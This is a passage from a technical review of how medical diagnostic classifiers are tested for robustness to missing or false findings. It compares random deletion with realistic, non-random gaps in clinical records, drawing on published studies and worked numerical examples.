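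Losing a random finding usually matters little because of how the expert system scores diseases. Physicians rated how strongly each finding suggests a disease and how often patients with the disease have that finding. A present finding adds 1 to 80 points to the disease's score, based on the first rating, and the absence of an expected finding subtracts 1 to 30, based on the second. Deleting a finding can therefore lower the right disease's score by anywhere from 2 to 110 points. Random deletion often removes a finding worth few points, and the remaining findings keep the right disease in first place.

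Ravuri and colleagues also withheld whole categories of findings from every test case. The table gives the accuracy of each method, including a logistic regression that they left out of the random tests.

| Findings available | Expert system | Probabilistic method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, signs and symptoms | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| History and signs | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
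| Signs and symptoms | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| History and symptoms | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Without signs (observations from a physical examination), the network's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.54, below the probabilistic method's. Ravuri and colleagues suggest that the trained models had learned to depend on signs because signs distinguish diseases well.

Withholding signs removes far more information than random removal does, so the two results are not directly comparable. Signs make up 58% of the non-laboratory findings in the knowledge base. In one example case, a patient with chronic myelocytic leukaemia, all seven findings appear to be signs, so the network would receive an empty profile. The experiment shows that a small loss under light random removal does not predict the loss when a whole type of information is unavailable, as in a telephone consultation.

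#### Separating lost information from unfamiliar input

In one experiment, a network trained on cases with laboratory results scored 0.99 on such cases and 0.58 when the test cases lacked them. A second network, trained without laboratory results, scored 0.92 on the same incomplete cases. The missing results therefore account for at most 7 of the 41 points the first network lost. At least 34 came from giving it profiles unlike those in its training data.

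Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.40, and retraining the model without laboratory results raised it to 0.73. At least 33 of the 55 percentage points lost were therefore due to input unlike the training data.

Accuracy also dropped, from 0.92 to 0.46, when the network trained without laboratory results received cases that included them. The added findings were correct and highly informative, but the network had not been trained to use them. A hospital that starts recording more about its patients can therefore make an existing classifier less accurate.

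### Replaced values in blood samples

Chuah and colleagues worked with blood samples from 159 children aged 3 to 10, 83 of whom were diagnosed with autism. They built six classifiers, including logistic regression, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) and a small neural network. Each classifier used five of the 24 measured metabolites.

The classifiers were retrained each time more of the values were replaced. Their accuracy fell almost linearly, from between 92% and 96% to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. It fell by about 4 percentage points for each additional 10% of values replaced.

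Chuah and colleagues propose using this line to estimate in advance how much random error a classifier can tolerate. They take 80% accuracy as the usual minimum for clinical use. A classifier that starts at 94% and loses 4.4 points per step would reach that minimum when about 32% of the values are random. The estimate requires no simulation, but it depends on accuracy falling in a straight line, which they observed in one dataset with two groups of similar size.

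The classifiers' scores on intact data are too close to rank them. The test set was 30% of 159 samples, or 48 patients, so the scores of 91.7%, 93.8% and 95.8% correspond to 44, 45 and 46 correct diagnoses. The random forest had the lowest score, and its results also varied most between draws. Chuah and colleagues attribute this partly to the forest having only 16 trees, and caution that the result applies to this forest, not to random forests in general.

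Gaussian noise did much less harm than replacement. With noise as large as the normal variation between patients, the random forest's accuracy fell to 84.7%, but logistic regression scored 95.4% and linear discriminant analysis rose from 93.8% to 94.4%. These losses are surprisingly small. For normally distributed measurements, independent noise of this size should lower an accuracy of 94% to about 84% if the five metabolites are independent and equally informative, or to about 88% if they all carry the same information.

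The published algorithm may explain this. It can be read as drawing one random number per metabolite and adding it to every patient's value. The program then rescales each metabolite to a common mean and spread. Rescaling would cancel a shift shared by all patients, except where the program had already set negative concentrations to zero. If the program worked this way, the Gaussian results show tolerance to a shared shift, not to separate errors in each patient's sample.

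Chuah and colleagues retrained the classifiers, so their line for replaced values does not apply to a classifier that first receives such values after training. Such a classifier could do worse, as Ravuri and colleagues' experiment with laboratory results shows.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes a hospital's labelled cases as part of its input and predicts a new patient's diagnosis without further training. TabPFN is the best-known family of such models. Several recent studies have removed inputs from these models' test cases, but none used symptom profiles.

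Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, removed the same randomly chosen features from every test case and filled each gap with that feature's average in the training data. This resembles a clinic that stops ordering certain tests, whereas independent deletion removes different findings from different patients. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, as a percentage of accuracy on the intact data, for four datasets that each have two possible outcomes. One dataset covers 918 heart disease patients with 11 features, and the other three are not medical. CatBoost is another boosted-tree program.

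| Features removed | TabPFN (first version) | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 19.2% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 24.9% | 26.1% |
| 80% | 23.5% | 23.8% | 31.0% | 32.8% |

TabPFN held up better than two of the three boosted-tree programs and about as well as the third, CatBoost. The three programs use the same general method but differed in robustness, so a result for one may not hold for the others.

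A poor classifier can also show only a small fall in performance. In the same benchmark, a neural network called NODE lost only 0.9% of its accuracy when 20% of the features were missing, but it ranked 23rd of 24 models at that level because its accuracy was already low with all the features present. *FlagGAM* (2026) presents a rule-based classifier that had the smallest average fall when the researchers masked 25% or 50% of the test entries, but notes that the smallest fall need not mean the best performance on corrupted data.

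In *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data*, Kearney, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to read small tables and tested it with individual values masked at random. Each prediction used eight labelled people and the unlabelled person to be diagnosed, and the masking affected both groups. The model's performance declined gradually as masking rose from 10% to 50% of values. At 50%, TabPFN matched it, while the other methods had deteriorated substantially. Because the model learns from the labelled people in its input, masking their values too is closer to retraining on damaged data than to damaging only the test set.

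A November 2026 study of intensive-care records, *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues, 2026), included a more recent version, TabPFN 3.5. The study limited the input to the first 24, 12 or 6 hours of each stay instead of 48. It measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Going from 48 hours to 6 lowered the models' AUROC by between 5.5 and 7.7 points on average, across predictions of death, diagnoses and length of stay.

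That loss is small given that the test removed seven eighths of the observation time. Intensive-care staff measure the same vital signs repeatedly, so the early readings contain much of the information in the later ones. A profile with five symptoms has far less repetition. The test also always removes the latest measurements, so the result does not show how TabPFN 3.5 would respond to random gaps.

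Some reports of noise tolerance in these models are about other kinds of noise. *TabICLv2* (2026) randomised the labels of training cases, and *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) added irrelevant columns and wrong training labels. Neither study deleted or falsified the informative inputs of test cases.

### Training on corrupted profiles

If a classifier fails because incomplete profiles look unfamiliar, its developer can include such profiles in the training data. Nushra and colleagues' corrupted copies, with 10% deletion and 0.5% false addition, served this purpose. Fifty copies per disease increased the training set from 609 profiles to 4,859. They then tested the classifiers on intact profiles over ten splits:

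| Classifier | Trained on real profiles | With corrupted copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 96.1% | 97.5% | 1.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 96.7% | 97.4% | 0.7 points |
| CatBoost | 85.8% | 95.9% | 10.1 points |
| XGBoost | 77.4% | 95.5% | 18.1 points |
| LightGBM | 66.8% | 95.3% | 28.5 points |

Only the three boosted-tree gains are statistically significant. Their p-value, corrected for testing twelve classifiers, is 0.023. This is the lowest value the test can give with ten splits, so the corrupted copies helped in every split. The large gains brought weak classifiers up to a level that naive Bayes had already reached without artificial profiles.

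LightGBM's gain of 28.5 points is the largest and the least reliable. Its accuracy with real profiles had a standard deviation of 21 points across splits, and it averaged 74.3% in a separate comparison over five splits. The result also depended on LightGBM's settings. The corrupted copies lowered its accuracy to 24.6% with settings chosen for the real profiles, but it reached 95.3% with settings chosen for the enlarged training set.

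#### Tuning and the apparent benefit of noise

A comparison can easily exaggerate the benefit of training noise if the classifier is poorly tuned. With the default α = 1, naive Bayes reached 60.8% accuracy when trained on real profiles and 97.2% when trained with corrupted copies. Choosing a better α raised the 60.8% to 96.1% without added noise.

The default, α = 1, fails because many diseases have few profiles. Suppose a rare disease has seven training profiles and a common one has 35. For a symptom that never occurs in either, the default gives a frequency of 1/9 for the rare disease and 1/37 for the common one. If a patient lacks 167 such symptoms, the program multiplies the rare disease's score by (8/9)^167 and the common disease's by (36/37)^167. This puts the rare disease at a disadvantage of more than three million to one before the program counts the symptoms the patient has. Adding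 50 profiles per disease makes α much less important, whether or not those profiles contain noise. Nushra and colleagues avoided the false conclusion by tuning the classifiers separately with and without the corrupted copies.

#### Which part of the noise helps

To find out why the copies helped, Nushra and colleagues kept each classifier's settings fixed and changed only the type of copy:

| Added to the real profiles | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | XGBoost | CatBoost |
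|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.1% | 96.7% | 77.4% | 85.8% |
| Exact copies | 95.3% | 95.0% | 68.3% | 90.2% |
| Copies with deletions | 97.7% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Copies with false additions | 93.7% | 95.4% | 71.8% | 91.1% |
| Copies with both | 97.7% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 96.1% |

Deletion accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Exact copies made XGBoost worse, so the extra training rows cannot explain its gain. If the one symptom a tree uses is missing from a tenth of the copies, adding trees that use the patient's other symptoms can reduce the training error.

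The gains may also have come from the similarity between the training and test profiles. Most of the Bangla test profiles differ from a training profile by at most one symptom, so deleting a symptom from a training profile can produce something very close to a test profile. These close matches do not explain all of the gains, because XGBoost still gained 16 points after Nushra and colleagues removed the nearest training profiles of the same disease.

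All of these gains were measured on intact test profiles, so the study shows that training noise can improve accuracy when no symptoms are missing. The robustness curves include only classifiers trained with corrupted copies. Without matching curves for classifiers trained on real profiles alone, we can't tell how much the noise improved tolerance to missing symptoms.

#### A comparison with missing inputs

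*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (Trottet, Doenz and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, using records of about 130,000 children's clinic visits in Tanzania and Rwanda. The paper's network processes one finding at a time, updating an internal summary of the patient after each, and skips the update when a finding is missing.

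During training, the network received the findings in random order and predicted the diagnoses after each one. It therefore learned from many combinations of one finding, two findings and so on. This has much the same effect as randomly deleting findings during training, but the developers did not have to choose a deletion rate.

The researchers then masked 30%, 50% or 70% of the test features at random. They compared the modular network with a conventional one that takes all the inputs at once, using AUPRC, which summarises precision over all levels of sensitivity. The modular network's advantage was 4% with no masking and grew to 12%, 15% and 22% at the three masking levels.

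They also trained a version that read the findings in a fixed order. It performed as well as the original random-order version on unmasked test cases, but its performance collapsed when features were missing, and at moderate to high levels of masking it was worse than the conventional network. A version that made predictions only after reading all the findings also deteriorated significantly. The difference between the fixed-order and random-order versions appeared only on incomplete profiles, so ordinary test scores could not have revealed it.

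Ravuri and colleagues used a simpler form of training noise in 2018. They added two common findings at random to each training case, and the resulting network regained much of the accuracy that the original network lost on corrupted cases. In the hardest addition test, which added five findings to each test case, its accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 92% with no noise in the training or test cases. Other settings for the training noise gave similar results.

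### When training and test noise match

A classifier trained on one kind of noise has an advantage in a test that uses the same kind. For example, naive Bayes trained on data with randomly deleted findings learns how much to discount a recorded 0. The discount is right if the test deletes findings at the same rate, but it may be wrong in a real clinic.

Take the earlier example of a finding that occurs in 99% of patients with disease a and 50% of patients with disease b, so that a 0 contributes −3.9 in complete records. Training with 10% deletion weakens this contribution to log(0.109 / 0.55) = −1.6. Now suppose that both fever and joint pain have these frequencies, and that a clinic always records fever but omits joint pain for half of the patients who have it:

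| Finding | Contribution of a 0 learned from 10% deletion | Correct contribution in this clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, always recorded | −1.6 | −3.9 |
| Joint pain, omitted half the time | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The classifier gives too little weight to a true absence of fever and too much to an unreliable 0 for joint pain. A test with 10% random deletion would not reveal either error, because each 0 in that test is as reliable as it was in training.

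The Bangla curves have part of this problem. Both training noise rates are also test levels. The harshest test levels are seven and four times the training rates, so the curves show how the classifiers perform with more noise than they were trained on. But the errors are still independent and every symptom is still equally likely to be lost, so the curves don't show how the classifiers would perform on a form that leaves out a whole group of related symptoms.

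Drawing new random gaps for the test does not solve the problem. *A cancer-type-aware framework for robust multimodal survival prediction under missing modalities* describes a program that predicts survival from tissue images, gene activity and clinical text. Its developers left out whole data sources during training, then withheld gene activity and text from 20%, 50% or 80% of patients in the test. They present the test as a check on arbitrary gaps because the program had not been trained on those particular patterns. The patterns were new, but a random process similar to the one used in training produced them.

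Training a program on the same kind of noise used in the test can also make a comparison between methods unfair. Ravuri and colleagues' second network was trained with added common findings, one of the two types of test noise. The expert system had no such training, although its developers could have changed its rules if they had known which errors to expect. The result shows that a trainable network can adapt to a known kind of error, but not that it would do better with an error that neither program's developers had anticipated.

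Chuah and colleagues used the same type and rate of corruption in the training and test patients' data. Their robustness curve therefore does not show how the classifier would perform if the laboratory's error rate changed after training.

A more demanding test is to train a classifier with one kind of error and evaluate it with another. For example, a developer could train one classifier on intact profiles and another on profiles with items deleted independently, then score both on intact profiles, profiles with independent deletion, and profiles missing all signs or all history items. If the noise-trained classifier does better only under independent deletion, it has adapted to that kind of noise. If it also does better when a whole category is missing, that would be better evidence that it has learned to combine whatever findings are available.

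## How real gaps and errors differ from random ones

Random deletion gives every present finding the same chance of going missing, but in real records that chance depends on the patient, the clinician and the clinic. Two sets of records with the same share of missing findings can therefore harm a classifier's performance by very different amounts.

### The same 90 deletions in different patients

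Suppose a test set contains 500 sick and 500 healthy people, and a classifier predicts disease whenever a particular finding is present. The finding is present in 400 of the sick people and 50 of the healthy people. Sensitivity is therefore 0.80, the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people whom the classifier calls sick) is 0.10, and the difference between them is 0.70. This difference would be 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one.

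A deletion rate of 20% removes 90 of the 450 findings. The result depends on who loses them:

| Findings deleted | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| At random: 80 from the sick, 10 from the healthy | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 90 from the sick | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 40 from the sick, 50 from the healthy | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the classifier does better than on the intact data because the deletions remove every false alarm. Something similar could happen if clinicians recorded the finding only when a patient looked ill. Data could also be missing only among sick patients, for instance if the sickest cannot answer questions.

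Random deletion therefore does not show the worst case or reliably estimate the average effect of gaps and errors in real records. Its result is near the bottom of the range here only because sick patients have eight of every nine findings. Repeating the test does not solve this problem. If every draw deletes exactly 90 findings at random, 95% of draws give a difference between about 0.54 and 0.58, so the shaded band on a robustness curve would exclude both 0.52 and 0.72.

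### Tests that follow a suspicion

Doctors usually order a test because something about the patient suggests it, so the existence of a result is itself a clue. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that for 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having had the test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later, whatever the result.

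For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were less likely to. Those 22 tests include cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the test.

The time of a test also helped predict survival. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that time. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction. Early-morning tests mostly come from hospital inpatients, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the effect.

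Sicker patients also have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those in class 4 of the anaesthetists' health scale, which means life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Deletion tests usually start from complete profiles. If a researcher selects these from a hospital's records, the test set will contain unusually sick patients before any values are deleted.

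### Classifiers that learn from gaps

Statisticians call missingness informative when a gap reveals something about the patient. A classifier can exploit it, and Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases*, tested how well this works with real gaps. They compared 12 methods on 13 prediction tasks from four databases: French trauma centres, a Boston hospital's intensive care, the UK Biobank and a US health survey. All the methods used boosted trees. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best, for some of them:

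| Treatment of gaps | With missingness indicators | Without indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with the mean | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Fill with the median | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Predict each value from the others | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Copy from similar patients | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| No filling: the trees handle gaps themselves | not needed | 4.3 |

Adding an indicator improved the rank of every filling method, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues take as a sign that the gaps were informative. There may also be a simpler reason, since trees can't easily separate filled values from measured ones without an indicator. Ranks also don't show how large the differences were. Still, filling gaps with a plain average and adding an indicator worked better than filling them with an elaborate prediction and no indicator. A test with randomly created gaps could not have shown how much the real gaps contributed.

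Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, fit a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs. If only age can be missing, they fit one model to the patients with a recorded age and another, without age, to the rest. The overall expected error is the average of the expected errors within each pattern, weighted by how often the pattern occurs. Minimising the error within every pattern therefore minimises the overall error, whatever caused the gaps.

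These pattern submodels generally predicted better than the usual methods of filling in missing values, both in simulations and in a reanalysis of a study of 9,105 patients. They work less well for rare patterns, because a model fitted to a dozen patients will predict poorly.

Mercaldo and Blume also describe the shortcut of fitting the model without age to all patients, even those whose age is known. This is valid only if ages are missing completely at random. A deletion test relies on the same assumption when it removes known ages and uses those patients to represent patients whose age was never recorded.

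Indicators do not always help. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, simulated visits by older adults at risk of falling. AUROC was about the same with and without indicators, under both MAR (gaps that depend on recorded data) and MNAR (gaps that depend on unrecorded data). Although the MNAR gaps were labeled "50% missing", only 17.5% of walking speeds were missing, because only the slowest quarter could go missing, each with a probability of 0.7.

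### When recording habits change

A classifier that learns from gaps depends on clinicians continuing to leave the same gaps. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this problem "the curse of knowing". Suppose a model has learned that patients without a cholesterol measurement are at low risk, because doctors did not measure it in people who seemed healthy. Once doctors know that the model uses cholesterol, they may measure it in more people, which would change what a missing measurement indicates about risk.

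Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one measurable risk factor and one hidden one. The measurement was missing for about half of them, mostly those with low values of both factors. The table shows AUROC in 20,000 new patients for a model with an indicator and for one that used multiple imputation, which fills gaps with plausible random values:

| Recording in the new patients | With an indicator | Multiple imputation |
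|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | 0.663 |

When measurement habits stayed the same, the indicator model beat the complete-data model, which scored 0.663, because the gaps contained information about the hidden risk factor. When the gaps became random, its score dropped almost to 0.5, the score for random guessing. It still gave every unmeasured patient a risk of about 20%, although these patients no longer differed from the rest, 34% of whom had the outcome. When everyone was measured, the model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model but overestimated their risk by 10 percentage points on average.

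The score of 0.663 for multiple imputation with half the values missing is probably too high. It equals the score with nothing missing, which the remaining values could not produce on their own. The imputation program used the patients' outcomes to fill the gaps in the training data, and Groenwold apparently did the same for the new patients, whose outcomes a clinic would not know in advance. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the indicator performs poorly than that imputation performs well.

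Recording can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the example of a hospital that starts to assess nurses on whether they tick a box for each routine check. The ticks then appear for every patient and stop being informative.

Ignoring the information in gaps can also make a model less robust. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examined how recording changes between weekday and weekend admissions. Models that ignored the recording process did worse under this change, while a network that also modelled which of 21 laboratory tests patients had, and the time between tests, was more robust. This may differ from Groenwold's result because Groenwold broke the link between gaps and risk completely, whereas weekend doctors presumably still order more tests for sicker patients.

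### Findings that go missing together

Laboratories run many tests as panels, so their results are often missing together, and skipping a physical examination leaves every sign it would have revealed unrecorded. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* covers 39 blood measurements that routine panels rarely include all at once. Questionnaire answers can also be missing in groups. In *CACTI*, Gorla, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a survey that asks about specific symptoms only if the patient has reported a broader health problem, so one "no" leaves a whole group of questions unanswered.

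Redundant findings can fail to protect a prediction when they go missing together. The balanced patient from the earlier example has five findings of equal weight, and the prediction flips in 0.7% of draws when each finding has an independent 20% chance of being missing. If all five findings instead come from one examination that staff skip for 20% of patients, the average loss is still one finding per patient, but the prediction flips 20% of the time. This is the same rate as for the hallmark patient, whose prediction depends on a single finding.

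Joint gaps can also do less harm than independent ones. With each finding deleted 20% of the time, the earlier decision tree that requires both fever and a rash misses 36% of patients who have both if the deletions are independent, but only 20% if the two findings always disappear together. For a tree that accepts either finding, the miss rate is 4% with independent deletion and 20% with joint deletion. When findings go missing together, independent deletion overstates the miss rate of rules that need several findings and understates it for rules that need any one of them.

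Ravuri and colleagues withheld all physical signs in one experiment, an extreme case of block deletion, and the ranking of their two best methods reversed.

### Sites, devices and patient groups

Some clinics record almost everything and others almost nothing. In a study of clinics in rural China, *Patients without records and records without patients*, observers sat in on 1,030 consultations and then looked for the electronic records. They found records for 98.7% of consultations at one village clinic and for none at another. The average rate of missing records in the study was 24%, which is far from the rate at either clinic.

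Hospitals also differ in their equipment. If a hospital's device cannot make a measurement, that measurement is missing for all of the hospital's patients. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of survival prediction from genetic data, reports that gaps are often structural because institutions use different laboratory methods and ways of working.

Gaps in medical records also depend on the patient's situation. *Making Symptoms Visible* compared children's own symptom reports during cancer treatment with their medical records. When a child reported serious pain, the records mentioned it 62.5% of the time if the child was in hospital and 22% of the time if the child was at home.

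An average over all sites can hide such differences even when a researcher examines patients with and without a measurement separately. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals. The researchers' programs predicted death or survival, and returned both answers when unsure, aiming to include the true outcome for 90% of patients. The researchers set the threshold for including an answer separately for patients with and without the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals.

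With results pooled across hospitals, this brought the worse-off group closer to the 90% target. For logistic regression, the average distance from the target fell from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three prediction methods, and XGBoost ended up further from the target. Pooling lets opposite errors cancel. A hospital at 95% and another at 85% average to 90%, although neither is at the target. Pooling also gives most weight to the hospitals where a group is common. A robustness test on data from several clinics should therefore report each clinic's results as well as the average.

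### Random and non-random gaps in the same patients

A researcher can isolate the effect of the damage mechanism by damaging the same cases in several ways at the same rate. *Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (Alzahrani, 2026) did this with simulated adults with sore throats, about 10% of whom had a streptococcal infection. Nine of the 12 inputs could go missing. The classifiers were trained on data with 10% random gaps, and the harsher tests raised the rate to 30%.

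The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for none). Lower is better, and predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.0897. Explainable boosting adds up a separate curve for each input, and Kumo is a tabular foundation model. One XGBoost version received clinical scores as extra inputs, and the other received those scores plus summaries of related findings.

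| Classifier | 10% random | 30% MCAR | 30% MAR | 30% MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo | 0.0694 | 0.0720 | 0.0711 | 0.0753 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0699 | 0.0737 | 0.0723 | 0.0773 |
| Explainable boosting | 0.0702 | 0.0736 | 0.0723 | 0.0783 |
| XGBoost with summaries | 0.0710 | 0.0741 | 0.0729 | 0.0770 |
| XGBoost with scores only | 0.0717 | 0.0760 | 0.0742 | 0.0808 |

Raising the share of missing values from 10% to 30% harmed every classifier about twice as much under MNAR as under MCAR (1.9 to 2.4 times), but only 0.6 to 0.7 times as much under MAR as under MCAR. Explainable boosting ranked second and XGBoost with summaries fourth under MCAR, and they swapped places under MNAR. The differences are small, but a developer who used random deletion to choose between them would have picked the one that did worse under MNAR.

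Alzahrani's formulas suggest why. Under MNAR, the odds of a gap were six times as high for a present finding as for an absent one. If a fifth of patients have a finding and 30% of its values are missing overall, the value is missing for about 63% of patients who have the finding but only 22% of those who don't. The classifiers had also trained on random gaps, so nothing in their training linked a gap to the finding being present.

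Under MAR, gaps were more common in patients with a cough, which makes a streptococcal infection less likely. Many of the missing values therefore belonged to patients whose risk was already low. Neither result holds for every MAR or MNAR pattern. If absent findings had been more likely to go missing than present ones, the MNAR test could have been the mildest of the three.

### Error rates in clinical records

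The deletion rate in a test is often a round number. Studies that compare records with patients' own reports offer a better basis for choosing it. *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer* checked charts for nine symptoms against a survey of the patients. The table converts its results, and those of the children's and Chinese studies, into deletion rates:

| Records and symptoms | Reported symptoms missing from the record |
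|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer, pain | 25% |
| Head and neck cancer, eight other symptoms | 64% to 96% |
| Children with cancer, serious pain, in hospital | 37.5% |
| Children with cancer, serious pain, at home | 78% |
| Rural Chinese clinics, respiratory and urinary symptoms | 98.9% |

English general practitioners also recorded far fewer symptoms than their patients reported. In *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test*, a study of people offered a stool test, patients reported a median of five symptoms, but their records contained a median of one.

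*Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors* reports that physicians underreported symptoms at rates from 13.0% for vomiting to 70.2% for joint pain. Nearly all of its percentages fit a common denominator of 77, so they are probably shares of all patients rather than of those who had the symptom. If so, the deletion rates, meaning the shares of patients with a symptom whose physicians did not report it, would be higher.

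By these standards, a deletion rate of 10% or 20% is mild for a classifier that reads symptoms from charts, and the 70% rate in the harshest Bangla tests is realistic. The chart rates do not apply to an app in which patients tick their own symptoms. They also overstate the errors somewhat, because a survey and a chart may refer to different days, and a doctor may leave out a symptom that seems irrelevant to the visit.

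A realistic rate for false additions is harder to choose. In the head and neck cancer study, charts listed a symptom that the patient denied in 0% to 10% of cases, except for pain (54%). Applying 10% to every absent symptom in the Bangla data would add about 17 false symptoms to each profile, which is far too many. The cancer study covered only symptoms that its researchers considered important for those patients, and a chart is unlikely to mention most other symptoms by mistake.

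Charts also rarely record that a symptom is absent. The review *The gap between guidelines and clinical practice in cancer-related fatigue management* found fatigue noted as present in 13% to 43% of records. The studies that looked for notes of its absence found none. If a program turns such charts into 0s and 1s, none of the 0s for fatigue is a confirmed absence.

### More realistic masks

A mask is the list of entries that a test hides in each profile. The simplest way to make masks more realistic is copy masking, which takes the lists of gaps from real patients' records, shuffles them, and applies each one to another patient's profile. A panel that is often missing as a whole in the records is then often hidden as a whole in the test, and rarely recorded findings are hidden more often than frequently recorded ones.

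Gorla and colleagues used a version of copy masking to train a program that fills gaps. It beat the next best method by an average of 13.4% under MNAR, 6.1% under MAR and 5.3% under MCAR, as measured by R², which shows how closely the filled values match the true ones. With MCAR gaps of equal frequency, copy masking is the same as random masking, so the 5.3% must come from other parts of the program, which also uses the column names. The larger lead under MNAR fits the idea that realistic masks help when gaps have structure.

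Copying masks, the patterns of missing values in real records, has two limits in a test of yes-no profiles. The source records must mark which values are missing, and a list of 0s and 1s does not. Shuffling the masks among patients also breaks the link between patients and their gaps, because a severely ill patient is as likely as anyone else to receive a healthy patient's mask. Copying masks only between patients with the same diagnosis, severity and clinic would preserve part of that link.

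Block deletion needs no source records. The researcher groups findings that share an origin, such as one examination, blood panel or page of a form, and deletes each group as a unit. The researcher can set each group's deletion rate by counting how often the clinic skips that step.

A mask can also depend on severity. In the English study, doctors tended to record rectal bleeding, abdominal pain and weight loss more often when patients rated them as more severe, although the numbers were small. A logistic formula can imitate this:

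P(deleted) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − b × severity)))

Here b sets how strongly severity lowers the chance that a finding is deleted. The researcher adjusts c so that the overall deletion rate matches the rate used for random deletion, which makes the comparison fair. Suppose half the patients are mild cases (severity 0) and half are severe (severity 1). With b = 1.8 and c = −0.73, the mask deletes about 33% of findings in mild cases and 7% in severe ones, or 20% overall.

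*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) uses a related formula, in which the chance that an input is missing depends on the value of one other input and on whether another is missing. The researchers estimated the links between missing inputs from a breast cancer dataset, so the simulated values went missing together about as often as the real ones. They chose the effects of the other inputs' values rather than estimating them from the data.

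*Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state which inputs may be missing together and whether the gaps will differ between a model's development and its use. In 240 simulated scenarios with data missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), some models needed up to twice the usual minimum number of training patients to perform as well as models built from complete data.

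### What the records cannot reveal

A realistic mask still rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the records. Suppose a hospital's records show a finding in 320 of 500 sick patients and 40 of 500 healthy ones. Random deletion at 20% would produce these numbers if the finding was present in 400 sick patients and 50 healthy ones. But the records would look the same if it was present in 410 sick patients and 40 healthy ones, and was missing from the records of 90 of the sick patients. The true difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate is 0.70 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

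Observed data cannot show whether values are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025) note in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* that even the standard test for data missing completely at random (MCAR) has little power to detect departures from MCAR in small datasets. Past records also cannot show how doctors will behave once they have the classifier.

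Estimating separate deletion rates for sick and healthy patients requires data from outside the records. A clinic can ask a sample of patients the full list of questions and compare the answers with their charts, as the symptom studies did, or run a blood test on everyone in the sample, as the UK Biobank did. The resulting rates apply at least to that clinic and period. Without such a sample, a researcher can only try several plausible masks and report the range of results.

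### Random deletion as a first screen

Random deletion is practical because it requires no data on real gaps and no access to hospital records, and researchers can report its few settings in one sentence. Another laboratory can reproduce the result exactly by using the same test set, rule, rate and random numbers. Random deletion also quickly exposes basic faults, such as a program that reads the code for "missing" as an ordinary number, or a classifier that relies on a single finding. A developer can fix these before starting a months-long audit of charts.

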